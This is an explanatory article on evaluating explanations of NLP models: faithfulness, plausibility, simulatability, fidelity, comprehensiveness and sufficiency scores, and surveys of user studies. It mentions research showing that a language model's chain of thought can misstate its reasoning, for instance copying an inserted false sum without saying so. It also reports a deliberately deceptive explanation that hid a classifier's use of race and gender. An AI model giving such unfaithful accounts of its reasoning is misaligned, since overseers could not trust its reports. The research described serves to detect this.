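# How to evaluate explanations of NLP models: choosing metrics and involving people

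## What explanations of language models are and what can be asked of them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of artificial intelligence that works with human language. NLP models label film reviews as positive or negative, translate documents, answer questions and write text. Most are neural networks, which compute an output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can simply look at those numbers and see the reason for the output. Researchers have therefore built methods to explain outputs, usually with highlighted words or a few sentences of reasons. Evaluating an explanation means finding out whether it accurately describes the model, whether people can learn from it, and whether it helps them do anything better. An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so each needs its own name and test.

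*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", from a collection of film reviews, as an example, with invented scores from a sentiment classifier. The correct label is negative, but the classifier gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18 and "positive" 0.82, and somebody wants to know why it is wrong.

### Forms of explanation

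Word highlights mark or score the input words that supposedly drove the output. The easiest to produce come from attention weights, which set how much each word's internal representation draws on the others. The network already computes these weights, so a developer only has to display them. Researchers disagree about whether they explain anything. Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainability in Practice* that attention in a sentiment model can focus on neutral words such as "the" and give too little weight to a word like "hate".

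Gradient methods measure how steeply the model's probability for a label, p(c|x), changes when the numbers that encode a word change slightly. A common score for a word is the length of the gradient vector ∇p(c|x) with respect to those numbers. A length has no sign, so the score for "unfulfilling" does not show whether the word pushed the classifier towards "positive" or away from it. The gradient can also be zero at a word that matters. Integrated gradients refines the method by averaging the gradients at points on a straight line from a blank input to the real one, then multiplying the average by the difference between the two inputs. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the review and on the blank input.

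Removal methods need no access to the model's internals. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), creates many variants of an input, for text typically by masking words. It then fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on these variants and uses the linear model's weights as word scores. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is based on the Shapley value from game theory. A word's score is its average effect on the output over every order in which the words could be added. Exact scores for the five-word phrase require outputs for 2⁵ = 32 subsets of words. A thirty-word review has more than a billion subsets, so in practice SHAP approximates the scores. Both methods are now used on transformer language models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025)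 points out that LIME's scores need not add up to the model's actual output, and that SHAP depends on a debatable choice of how to "remove" a word from a sentence.

A written explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences, for instance "The reviewer calls the film handsome, which is praise." A self-explanation is one that a language model writes for its own output. If it comes before the answer, it is a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model typically writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds the three sides, and answers 30 cm.

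Sentences can express abstract ideas that highlights cannot, but Madsen and colleagues argue that the forms people understand most easily may reflect the model less closely. Many researchers overlook this. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and estimated that in 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depends on the chain being an account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, the count was 14 of 35. These figures are rough because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

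### Four properties

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what made the model produce its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for treating it as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

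For chains of thought, Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions:

1. Each step is causally relevant. If one could replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step was idle.
2. The answer causally depends on the steps. Put the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the triangle prompt, and a model may copy it and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from.
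3. The chain is complete, in that it discloses every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
4. The reasoning is sound by the standards of the subject.

The last condition, soundness, can conflict with the rest, because a faithful account of a model's bad reasoning would be unsound. The paper acknowledges this and does not treat soundness as a strict requirement.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how closely it matches the reasons people give. It varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that a layperson may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms even though a doctor would spot an error in it. They add that people labelling the same text for something like hate speech disagree on both the labels and the reasons, so a single reference explanation is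 a poor standard for comparison.

Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two ways to test it. In forward simulation people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input. The result to report is the simulatability gain:

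simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people correctly predict the sentiment classifier's output on 62 of 100 reviews unaided and on 70 with highlights, the gain is 8 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points from the self-explanations of current language models, with other language models making the predictions instead of people.

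Usefulness is how much an explanation improves its reader's performance on a task they have to do. For an editor who checks the classifier's labels before publication, it would be the number of additional errors they catch with the explanation.

The film review shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose the classifier was trained on a collection full of admired dramas and outputs "positive" here because of the word "drama". A highlight on "handsome" is then plausible, because a person would have picked that word, but unfaithful, because removing it would not change the output. A highlight on "drama" looks absurd but is faithful, and a developer would find it more useful because it exposes the fault. With a large language model, a highlight might not identify the cause of the output at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such models may still predict a sentiment after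 every word expressing one has been removed from the input.

A printout of all the classifier's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could predict anything from it. Plausibility does not guarantee simulatability either. Hase and Bansal tested explanations on film reviews and income records, and found that people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped people foresee the model's outputs. A composite of several methods was among the best rated but did not clearly improve people's predictions.

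An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the highlights that look sensible and distrust the others, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with any output. They conclude that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

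### Fidelity is a weaker claim than faithfulness

Some explanations are themselves simple models that produce outputs of their own, such as LIME's linear model or a short list of if-then rules. For these one can measure fidelity, the agreement between the simple model's outputs and those of the original. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write B for the original and E for the explanation, and define

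fidelity = 1 − L(E, B), where L(E, B) is the average of ℓ(E(x), B(x)) over inputs x

The simplest ℓ is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they agree. Fidelity is then the share of inputs on which they agree. A rule list that gives the same label as the classifier on 95 of 100 reviews has a fidelity of 0.95.

The fidelity formula does not measure how either model reaches its output. Suppose that "suspense" and "drama" always occur in the same reviews, and the classifier relies on "drama". The rule "positive if the review contains 'suspense'" agrees with the classifier every time, so its fidelity is 1 even though it names the wrong word. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. They then built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and an explanation that replaced both with acceptable features such as earlier jail terms. Experts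 in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw its actual rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanation to deceive, so the study shows how misleading a high-fidelity explanation can be, but not how often ordinary methods mislead.

Papers use the word "fidelity" differently. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists it as another name for faithfulness. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a special case of faithfulness, which assumes that a simple model whose outputs match the original model's must also reason in a similar way. The "suspense" rule breaks that assumption, and *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues,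 2020) likewise cautions that the two models may have completely different mechanisms.

Simulatability has part of the same problem. Someone who has learned the "suspense" rule will predict the classifier very well on ordinary reviews and show a large gain. The mistake shows up only on a counterfactual input that contains one of the two words without the other, such as "handsome but unfulfilling drama". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes gains in prediction as evidence of faithfulness. The gains do show that self-explanations carry information about what a model will do, but how far they reveal its reasons depends on whether the test inputs separate causes that usually occur together.

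### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. In NLP the measure is usually one of faithfulness, such as comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's score when a tester removes the words the explanation highlights. Doshi-Velez and Kim meant a broader class of proxies, including how few features a model uses. They considered this kind of evaluation most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model, when a method is immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

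In human-grounded evaluation, people perform a simplified task. Participants can often be lay people, so studies can be larger and cheaper. They might choose the better of two explanations, or carry out forward or counterfactual simulation. Plausibility and simulatability are mainly evaluated at this level.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in its intended use with its intended users, such as doctors diagnosing patients or students whose later test scores show whether a homework hint worked. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human helps with the same task. This is the most direct test of usefulness, but it is slow and specific to one application. Madsen and colleagues found that NLP researchers rarely attempt it.

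An explanation that does well in a less demanding evaluation may still do poorly in a more demanding one. Liao and colleagues cite evidence that simulation tests have limited power to predict results in real tasks, and their example suggests why. A person who takes advice from a model needs to know when the model is likely to be wrong. The editor may correctly predict that the classifier will label the review "positive" without knowing that the label is wrong.

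### Starting from a purpose

The choice of property and test therefore depends on who will use the explanation and for what. Luo and colleagues advise developers to settle four points first: whether the user needs the reason for one output or an understanding of the whole model, how much time the user has, what the user already knows, and which parts of the problem need explaining. For example, someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has only moments, while someone investigating discrimination may have hours.

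Liao and colleagues asked 35 researchers and practitioners in explainable AI, and 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets, to rate how important twelve criteria were in different situations, on a scale of one to five. Faithfulness came first overall. For improving a model, which only the experts rated, faithfulness scored 4.61, followed by stability (similar explanations for similar inputs) at 4.27. For auditing, the two groups combined rated faithfulness 4.66 and completeness 4.28. For decision support, completeness dropped to 3.34, and the top criterion, at 4.31, was that the explanation convey how uncertain the model is. These ratings are opinions from small samples about what would help, and no participant used an explanation to perform a task, but they suggest that one ranking of methods will not suit every purpose.

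That survey did not cover contesting a decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues include it, with auditing and debugging, among the uses of self-explanations, and they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right for these three uses, because the reader wants to know about the model. It is less clear for decision support, where Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that a decision-maker treat a self-explanation as an argument to weigh. An editor can check an argument about "unfulfilling" against the review itself, regardless of how the classifier worked, so the explanation should then be judged by whether it improves the editor's decisions.

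| Purpose | Who uses the explanation | Property that matters most | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Developer | Faithfulness, with stability across similar inputs | Without people: change what the explanation points to and see whether the output changes. Then check whether developers find known faults with its help. |
| Auditing a model | Regulator or internal reviewer | Faithfulness, especially completeness | Without people: vary a factor that the explanation leaves out, such as gender, and see whether the output changes. |
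| Supporting a decision | Doctor, editor or other decision-maker | Usefulness | With people on the real task: compare decisions with and without the explanation, separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. |
| Contesting a decision | Person whom the decision affects | Faithfulness for that one output, and simulatability on changed inputs | Make the change that the explanation implies would alter the result, and run the model again. Then ask people to predict which changes would alter it. |

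## How published research evaluates explanations, and why so little of it does

Research on explanations has three gaps, which surveys of the literature often fail to distinguish. Some authors propose a way of explaining a model but never measure the explanations it produces. Others measure them without involving people, so nobody learns whether readers can understand or use the explanations. Researchers also seldom test the metrics they use in place of people. A paper can close one gap and leave the others open. For example, a new highlighting method may score very well on comprehensiveness even though nobody has checked that metric and no reader has seen the highlights.

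Most available counts cover explainable AI in general, including explanations of image classifiers and models for tabular data. Two of the surveys below also give figures for NLP.

### Explanations that nobody measures

Danilevsky and colleagues read 50 papers on explainable NLP from the seven years up to 2020. Thirty-two either reported no standard evaluation or evaluated informally, typically by showing a few explanations and discussing how well they agreed with human intuition. Twelve papers compared the explanations with reference data, and nine had people evaluate them. Many of the papers did not state which property they were evaluating.

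Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) conducted a larger review of the same period, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched the titles of papers at twelve computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning selected examples that look reasonable, and 58% included a quantitative evaluation. The share with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period.

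Selected examples are weak evidence because authors can pick the good ones and because readers cannot judge an explanation's accuracy by looking at it. In the earlier film review example, someone who finds the highlight on "drama" odd cannot tell whether the classifier relies on the wrong word or the method has highlighted a word that the classifier ignores. An explanation that looks sensible may also fail to reflect what the classifier does. Nauta and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which the highlighted regions looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using the classifier.

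A quantitative evaluation does not necessarily test faithfulness either. Nauta and colleagues sorted the measurements into twelve properties and found that most papers with any measurement covered only one or two. The most common were agreement with prior knowledge (plausibility) and how fully the explanation accounts for the model's output. Faithfulness was measured less often, so some of the 58% showed only that their explanations looked right.

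The most recent large count is by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They collected 617 papers on explainability from the leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 17% proposed a new metric. The 44% that did not claim to test faithfulness may have measured something else.

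These percentages are approximate. To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The checks were also spread over 20 different questions, so they show little about the accuracy of any one percentage. The questions were about what authors claim to have done, so a weak faithfulness test counts towards the 56% as much as a strong one.

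### Measurement without people

In the same set of 617 papers, only 11% reported a user study. The share was between 9% and 11% at each of the six conferences the papers came from. Moshkovitz and colleagues did the same count for 108 papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, the main NLP conference, and found user studies in 19.6%. The nine papers that Danilevsky and colleagues found among 50 are 18%. The two counts used different methods, but they provide no evidence that NLP researchers involve people much more often than they did five years earlier.

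Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of the 312 papers they reviewed. That share stayed near 20% from year to year, while quantitative evaluation became slightly more common. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 16 papers, involved domain experts.

By far the lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they searched Scopus, a database of publications and preprints, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A second search, for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", narrowed these to 253. Three people assessed each paper and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, they found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

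Many of the 128 studies were poor. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors. Studies often used college students instead of the professionals the system was meant for, and some relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues describe studies that only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them choose between the authors' explanation and one with obvious logical flaws.

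A related weakness is the choice of comparison. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, object that most studies survey users to compare a study's own explanation with no explanation at all. They argue that almost any explanation, correct or not, will raise satisfaction compared with none. Such studies are included in counts of user studies, but they cannot show that an explanation is good.

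Omitting a user study is not always a fault, since people's approval of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful. Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments for testing without people. Participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that reflect the network more closely. Crowd workers are often badly paid, and results from user studies are rarely replicable. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could assess. These arguments support automatic tests of faithfulness, but they don't justify omitting a user study when a paper claims that an explanation makes a model understandable, because that is a claim about people.

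### Why the reported shares run from 0.7% to 22%

| Survey | Papers counted | How the survey identified studies with people | Share with such a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | 50 on explainable NLP, up to 2020 | At least two reviewers analysed each paper | 18% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Reviewers read the main text | 22% |
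| Moshkovitz and colleagues, main count | 617 from three machine-learning conferences, mostly 2023–2024 | A language model answered a question about each paper | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, NLP count | 108 from ACL 2025 | The same | 19.6% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI in a general database | A keyword filter on titles and abstracts, then three human assessors | 0.7% |

These figures can all be correct for what each survey counted. They differ partly because the surveys included different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues kept only papers that introduce, apply or evaluate a method for explaining a model, and calculated the 22% from those that introduce one. The Scopus search included any paper with the search terms in its title or abstract, except reviews and papers not in English. Some of those papers use explanations for scientific discovery. Suh and colleagues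 accept that such work may not need a user study, but think it is a small minority.

The keyword filter probably accounts for more of the difference. To pass, a paper's title or abstract had to contain "human", "user" or a similar word shortly before one like "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list of terms does not include "study" or "participant", so an abstract that mentions "a user study with 60 participants" would fail, as would any paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

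Suh and colleagues anticipate errors in the search and point out that even a tenfold correction would bring the share only to 7%. But the correction could be larger. If 11% of the Scopus papers had user studies, as at the machine-learning conferences, that would be about 2,000 papers, 16 times as many as the filter found. The rate may well be lower for the Scopus papers, so 11% is not a better estimate for them. Still, 0.7% is a minimum and should not be quoted as the share of explainable AI papers that involve people. For NLP, the best available figure is one paper in five.

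Estimates of how many studies evaluate their explanations also depend on what counts as an evaluation. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) cites an earlier literature review in which 32% of studies had no evaluation, 59% had an informal user study and only 9% had a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics. The same papers can support a claim that most researchers involve users or that hardly any do so properly, depending on whether informal studies count.

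### Metrics that nobody tests

Researchers who test explanations without people depend on their metrics, and there are many to choose from. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic metrics, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups of similar ones. In the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 17% of papers proposed a metric, which would come to roughly a hundred papers at three conferences in about two years.

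Few of these metrics come with evidence that they work. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of metrics from 2021 to 2025. They found that authors who propose a metric seldom analyse its sensitivity or stability, for instance by checking whether the scores change with an arbitrary setting. Authors also rarely validated metrics outside their original context or acknowledged that metrics can disagree, and different papers used the same name for different calculations. The review gives no percentage for untested metrics, so the size of this gap is less certain than that of the other two.

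One common metric for highlights removes the top-scoring parts of an input step by step and records how quickly the model's confidence falls, much as comprehensiveness does. Whoever runs it must choose what replaces the removed parts, such as a blank or a realistic substitute, and the score depends heavily on that choice. If two papers use different replacements, their scores may not be comparable, and readers won't know this unless both papers state what they used.

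The 56% of papers that claim to test faithfulness are less reassuring than they seem. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that the available tests measure different aspects of faithfulness, and that a method may pass some and fail others. So an author can report a test that the method passes, and readers have no agreed standard by which to object.

### Proposed causes

The most obvious reason is that user studies are slow and expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers may avoid them for this reason, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. Experts are especially hard to recruit. But time and money don't explain why so many papers measure nothing, since removing highlighted words from a review and running the classifier again takes very little time. The share of papers with user studies also varied by conference. It was 19.6% at ACL and 19.2% at CVPR,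 a computer vision conference, against 11% at the machine-learning conferences, with no obvious reason why studies should be easier or less expensive for the first two groups. The ACL and CVPR samples are small, but the difference suggests that a research community's habits matter as well as its budget.

Conferences may encourage those habits by rewarding novelty. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that three-quarters of the machine-learning papers and 66% of the ACL papers mainly proposed a new method. They want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a substantial contribution, not as supporting material for a method. Their figures fit the idea that conferences reward novelty, but they cover only published papers. Testing it would require comparing acceptance rates for submissions with and without thorough evaluations.

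The count by Suh and colleagues suggests that awareness of the problem is not enough. Of the 253 papers that passed their filter, eleven cited a well-known 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues, who had looked at 23 workshop papers on explainable AI and found no tests with people. Only six of those eleven included such a test.

Undefined goals may also explain why so little research evaluates explanations. By the language model's count, 11% of the machine-learning papers formally defined explainability, although about 20% emphasised theory. An author who promises only that an explanation "helps trust" has not said whose trust, in what, or what result would show that the explanation had failed. Moshkovitz and colleagues contrast this with counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's output. Anyone can make that change and check whether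 the output changes.

However, the number of formal definitions is a poor measure of this problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept a goal that isn't mathematical as long as it specifies what the author is explaining and to whom. A clear goal makes a good test possible, but researchers evidently run user studies without a formal definition. Only 3.6% of the ACL papers had one, a third of the share at the machine-learning conferences, yet the ACL papers included user studies nearly twice as often.

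Part of the shortfall may arise because one research group introduces a method and another tests it on people later. Specialists in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, run more user studies and publish them at their own conferences, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out. Nauta and colleagues found 49 papers that applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing one, and the number rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020. A count of papers therefore overstates the share of methods that nobody ever tests, though probably not by much, because new methods appear far faster than anyone could test them all, and later studies are likely to concentrate on well-known ones such as LIME and SHAP.

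### No agreed way to check an explanation

The cause with the best direct evidence is the lack of an agreed protocol. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project, about 70% of them academics. Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) reported that they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Respondents could name several ways in which they had checked correctness:

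| How respondents checked that explanations were correct | Share of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but assumed they were correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were unsure whether they were correct | 8.8% |

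The most common check is to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility. Judging an explanation correct because it matches expectations also measures plausibility. Respondents also chose their methods more often for ease of use (52.9%) or popularity (47.1%) than for the rigorous research behind them (29.4%).

Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics are relevant to their work. That may be right, but the survey did not ask why people had not used a metric. Someone faced with dozens of metrics and no guidance on which to choose would give the same answers.

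Interviews with NLP specialists support the second reading. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024, ten from industry and five from universities. All had used LIME, SHAP or both. They said above all that a useful explanation should be faithful and easy to understand. Evaluation was a common difficulty. Some complained that there was no consensus on metrics, and others that they had no benchmark for comparing explanations from different methods.

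They also wanted more datasets in which people have written or marked the correct explanation. These would make plausibility easier to measure, but not the faithfulness that the interviewees asked for. Mohammadi and colleagues have since proposed a protocol that combines shared technical metrics with additional checks for each field, but it is only a proposal, not an agreed standard.

In the survey, 76.5% of respondents said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, while 11 of the 15 interviewees considered current methods insufficient for their goals. These answers are compatible, because a method can help somewhat and still fall short. Both samples are small and self-selected. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 agreed to take part. Their interviewees also worked mainly on classification and regarded LIME and SHAP as impractical for large language models,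 so the interviews describe an older kind of system than many developers now use. More importantly, satisfaction is poor evidence that the methods work when almost half of the survey respondents did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

### Whether methods should come first

Some researchers would defend developing methods before definitions and evaluation protocols. New methods give practitioners something to try now, while definitions and protocols may take years. If many existing methods are broken, building theory around them would be wasted effort. Deep learning is also a precedent, since researchers found network designs that worked before anyone had a theory of why.

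Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a measure of progress from early on, because everyone could see when a network made fewer errors on a shared benchmark. Explanation methods have no comparable measure, so producing them faster gives people more to choose from without showing which are better. As for broken methods, the foundations Moshkovitz and colleagues have in mind are mainly goals and tests for future methods to meet, rather than theorems about existing ones. They do not ask for a pause in building methods.

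This answer is persuasive, but it supports measurement more strongly than formal definitions. Deep learning advanced with good benchmarks and little theory, and explanation research might too if researchers could agree on tests that measure something people need.

Researchers also have a good reason to delay some studies with people. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from HCI researchers that user studies early in design can kill creative ideas or promote poor ones. Automatic tests suit a new method better at that stage, but researchers who rely on them should limit their claims to the model. Suh and colleagues found that many researchers who ran no human evaluation thought their explanations were obviously clear because they were short or in ordinary language. Such explanations can still confuse readers, and only a study with readers can show whether these did.

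## Testing highlighted words by removing them

If a model relied on the words that an explanation highlights, deleting those words should change its output. Most automatic tests of word highlights use this idea. They are easy to run, because the tester needs only the model, some texts and a score for every word. But the results are hard to interpret, because deleting a word also damages the sentence around it.

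### The procedure

The standard version comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets for tasks such as judging film reviews and checking claims against sources. For a classifier, the test has six steps:

1. Run the model on the full text. Record the label it predicts and the probability it gives that label.
2. Rank the words by the explanation's scores, highest first.
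3. Fix how many words count as highlighted, for example the top 10%.
4. Make two altered texts, one without the highlighted words and one with nothing else.
5. Run the model on both. Record the probability of the original label, even if the model now prefers another.
6. Repeat with other cut-offs, average over the cut-offs, and then average over all the texts.

If p is the probability of the original label, the two scores are:

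comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

High comprehensiveness suggests the model needed the highlighted words. Low sufficiency suggests those words alone are enough for the same output. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the highlighted words, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency means it was more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the full text, perhaps because the rest of the text pointed the other way.

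Every explanation in a comparison must highlight the same number of words. An explanation that highlights the whole text has a sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness, but it doesn't show which words mattered. DeYoung and colleagues used cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so each text takes eleven runs of the model, one on the full text and two at each cut-off. Suppose that deleting the words lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.53 at the five cut-offs. The average is 0.24, but their formula also counts a step at which no words are deleted, so it divides by six and gives 0.20. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

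Other researchers calculate the score differently, so scores may not be comparable across papers. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) leaves out the 1% cut-off. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) removes one word at a time until none is left, and for sufficiency starts with the lowest-scored words.

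A score also needs a baseline, and the simplest is a random ranking of the words. These are some of the ERASER results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither:

| Source of the highlights | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
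|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random words | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the sentence pairs, the words with the highest attention weights did worse than random words on sufficiency. LIME did best throughout, but it has an advantage because it also works by masking words. Edin and colleagues report a more general criticism, that a removal score may measure how closely an explanation method resembles the test. Hase and colleagues matched the method to the test as closely as possible by searching directly for the words that give the best score. Their search beat the next best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness.

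### When the two scores disagree

In an invented example, a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the sentence "The plot is dull and the acting is not good enough to save it". Explanation A highlights "dull" and explanation B highlights "not".

| | Explanation A: "dull" | Explanation B: "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the full sentence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability without the highlighted word | 0.45 | 0.30 |
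| Probability with the highlighted word alone | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Explanation B, which highlights "not", scores better on comprehensiveness. Deleting "not" makes the sentence say that good acting saves the film, so the probability of "negative" drops sharply. Deleting "dull" has less effect because the sentence still contains a complaint. Explanation A, which highlights "dull", scores better on sufficiency because "dull" alone is strong evidence of a bad review, while "not" alone is only weak evidence.

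Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They argue that this isn't necessarily a measurement error. Calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify which claim about the model it supports, and each score tests a different claim. Explanation B supports the claim that the output depended on "not", and explanation A supports the claim that "dull" was enough to produce it.

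A tester should therefore decide which claim matters before looking at the scores. Someone contesting a decision wants to know what it depended on, which is closer to what comprehensiveness measures. An editor who reads only the highlighted words of a long review needs those words to be enough to support the label, which is closer to what sufficiency measures. If the explanation has no single purpose, reporting both scores is best.

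### Sentences with holes

The main fault of the test is that removing words produces an out-of-distribution input. The classifier learned from complete sentences, not ones with missing words like "The plot is and the acting is not good enough to save it". The probability may fall because "dull" mattered or because the model never learned to handle such sentences. Measuring sufficiency changes the text even more. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens (words or pieces of words), so at the 1% cut-off the model sees about eight tokens of an average review.

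The clearest measurement of the damage comes from images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each picture with its average colour. An ordinary image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered pictures evidently still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the first network could not use it because they looked unlike anything in its training. This comparison may overstate the damage, since a new network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored.

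Hooker and colleagues also showed that the damage can make a bad explanation look good. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried any information, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy soon fell, as if the useless features had been important. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all twelve useless features.

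It is less obvious what this means for an explanation of one particular model. Hase and colleagues argue that even though replacing words unambiguously changed this model's output, the change may have little to do with anything the model learned. They imagine a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary, whose explanations are tested by replacing words with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word. Each test input is then the mask token alone, which the classifier never saw in training, so the classifier's output depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers from which training began. A highlight would then not reflect what the model learned from data, which is what people expect it to show.

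Removing parts of the input may disrupt text models less than image models. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) masked a random 10% of the input and measured accuracy. An image classifier fell from 73% to 42%. On sentences from film reviews, an older type of network (an LSTM) fell only from 82% to 80%, and a small transformer fell from 81% to 73%. They also made good explanations progressively worse by adding noise, then checked whether removal scores ranked them in the right order. On text, the plain removal score ranked them almost perfectly. They conclude that simple removal is usually adequate for language tasks.

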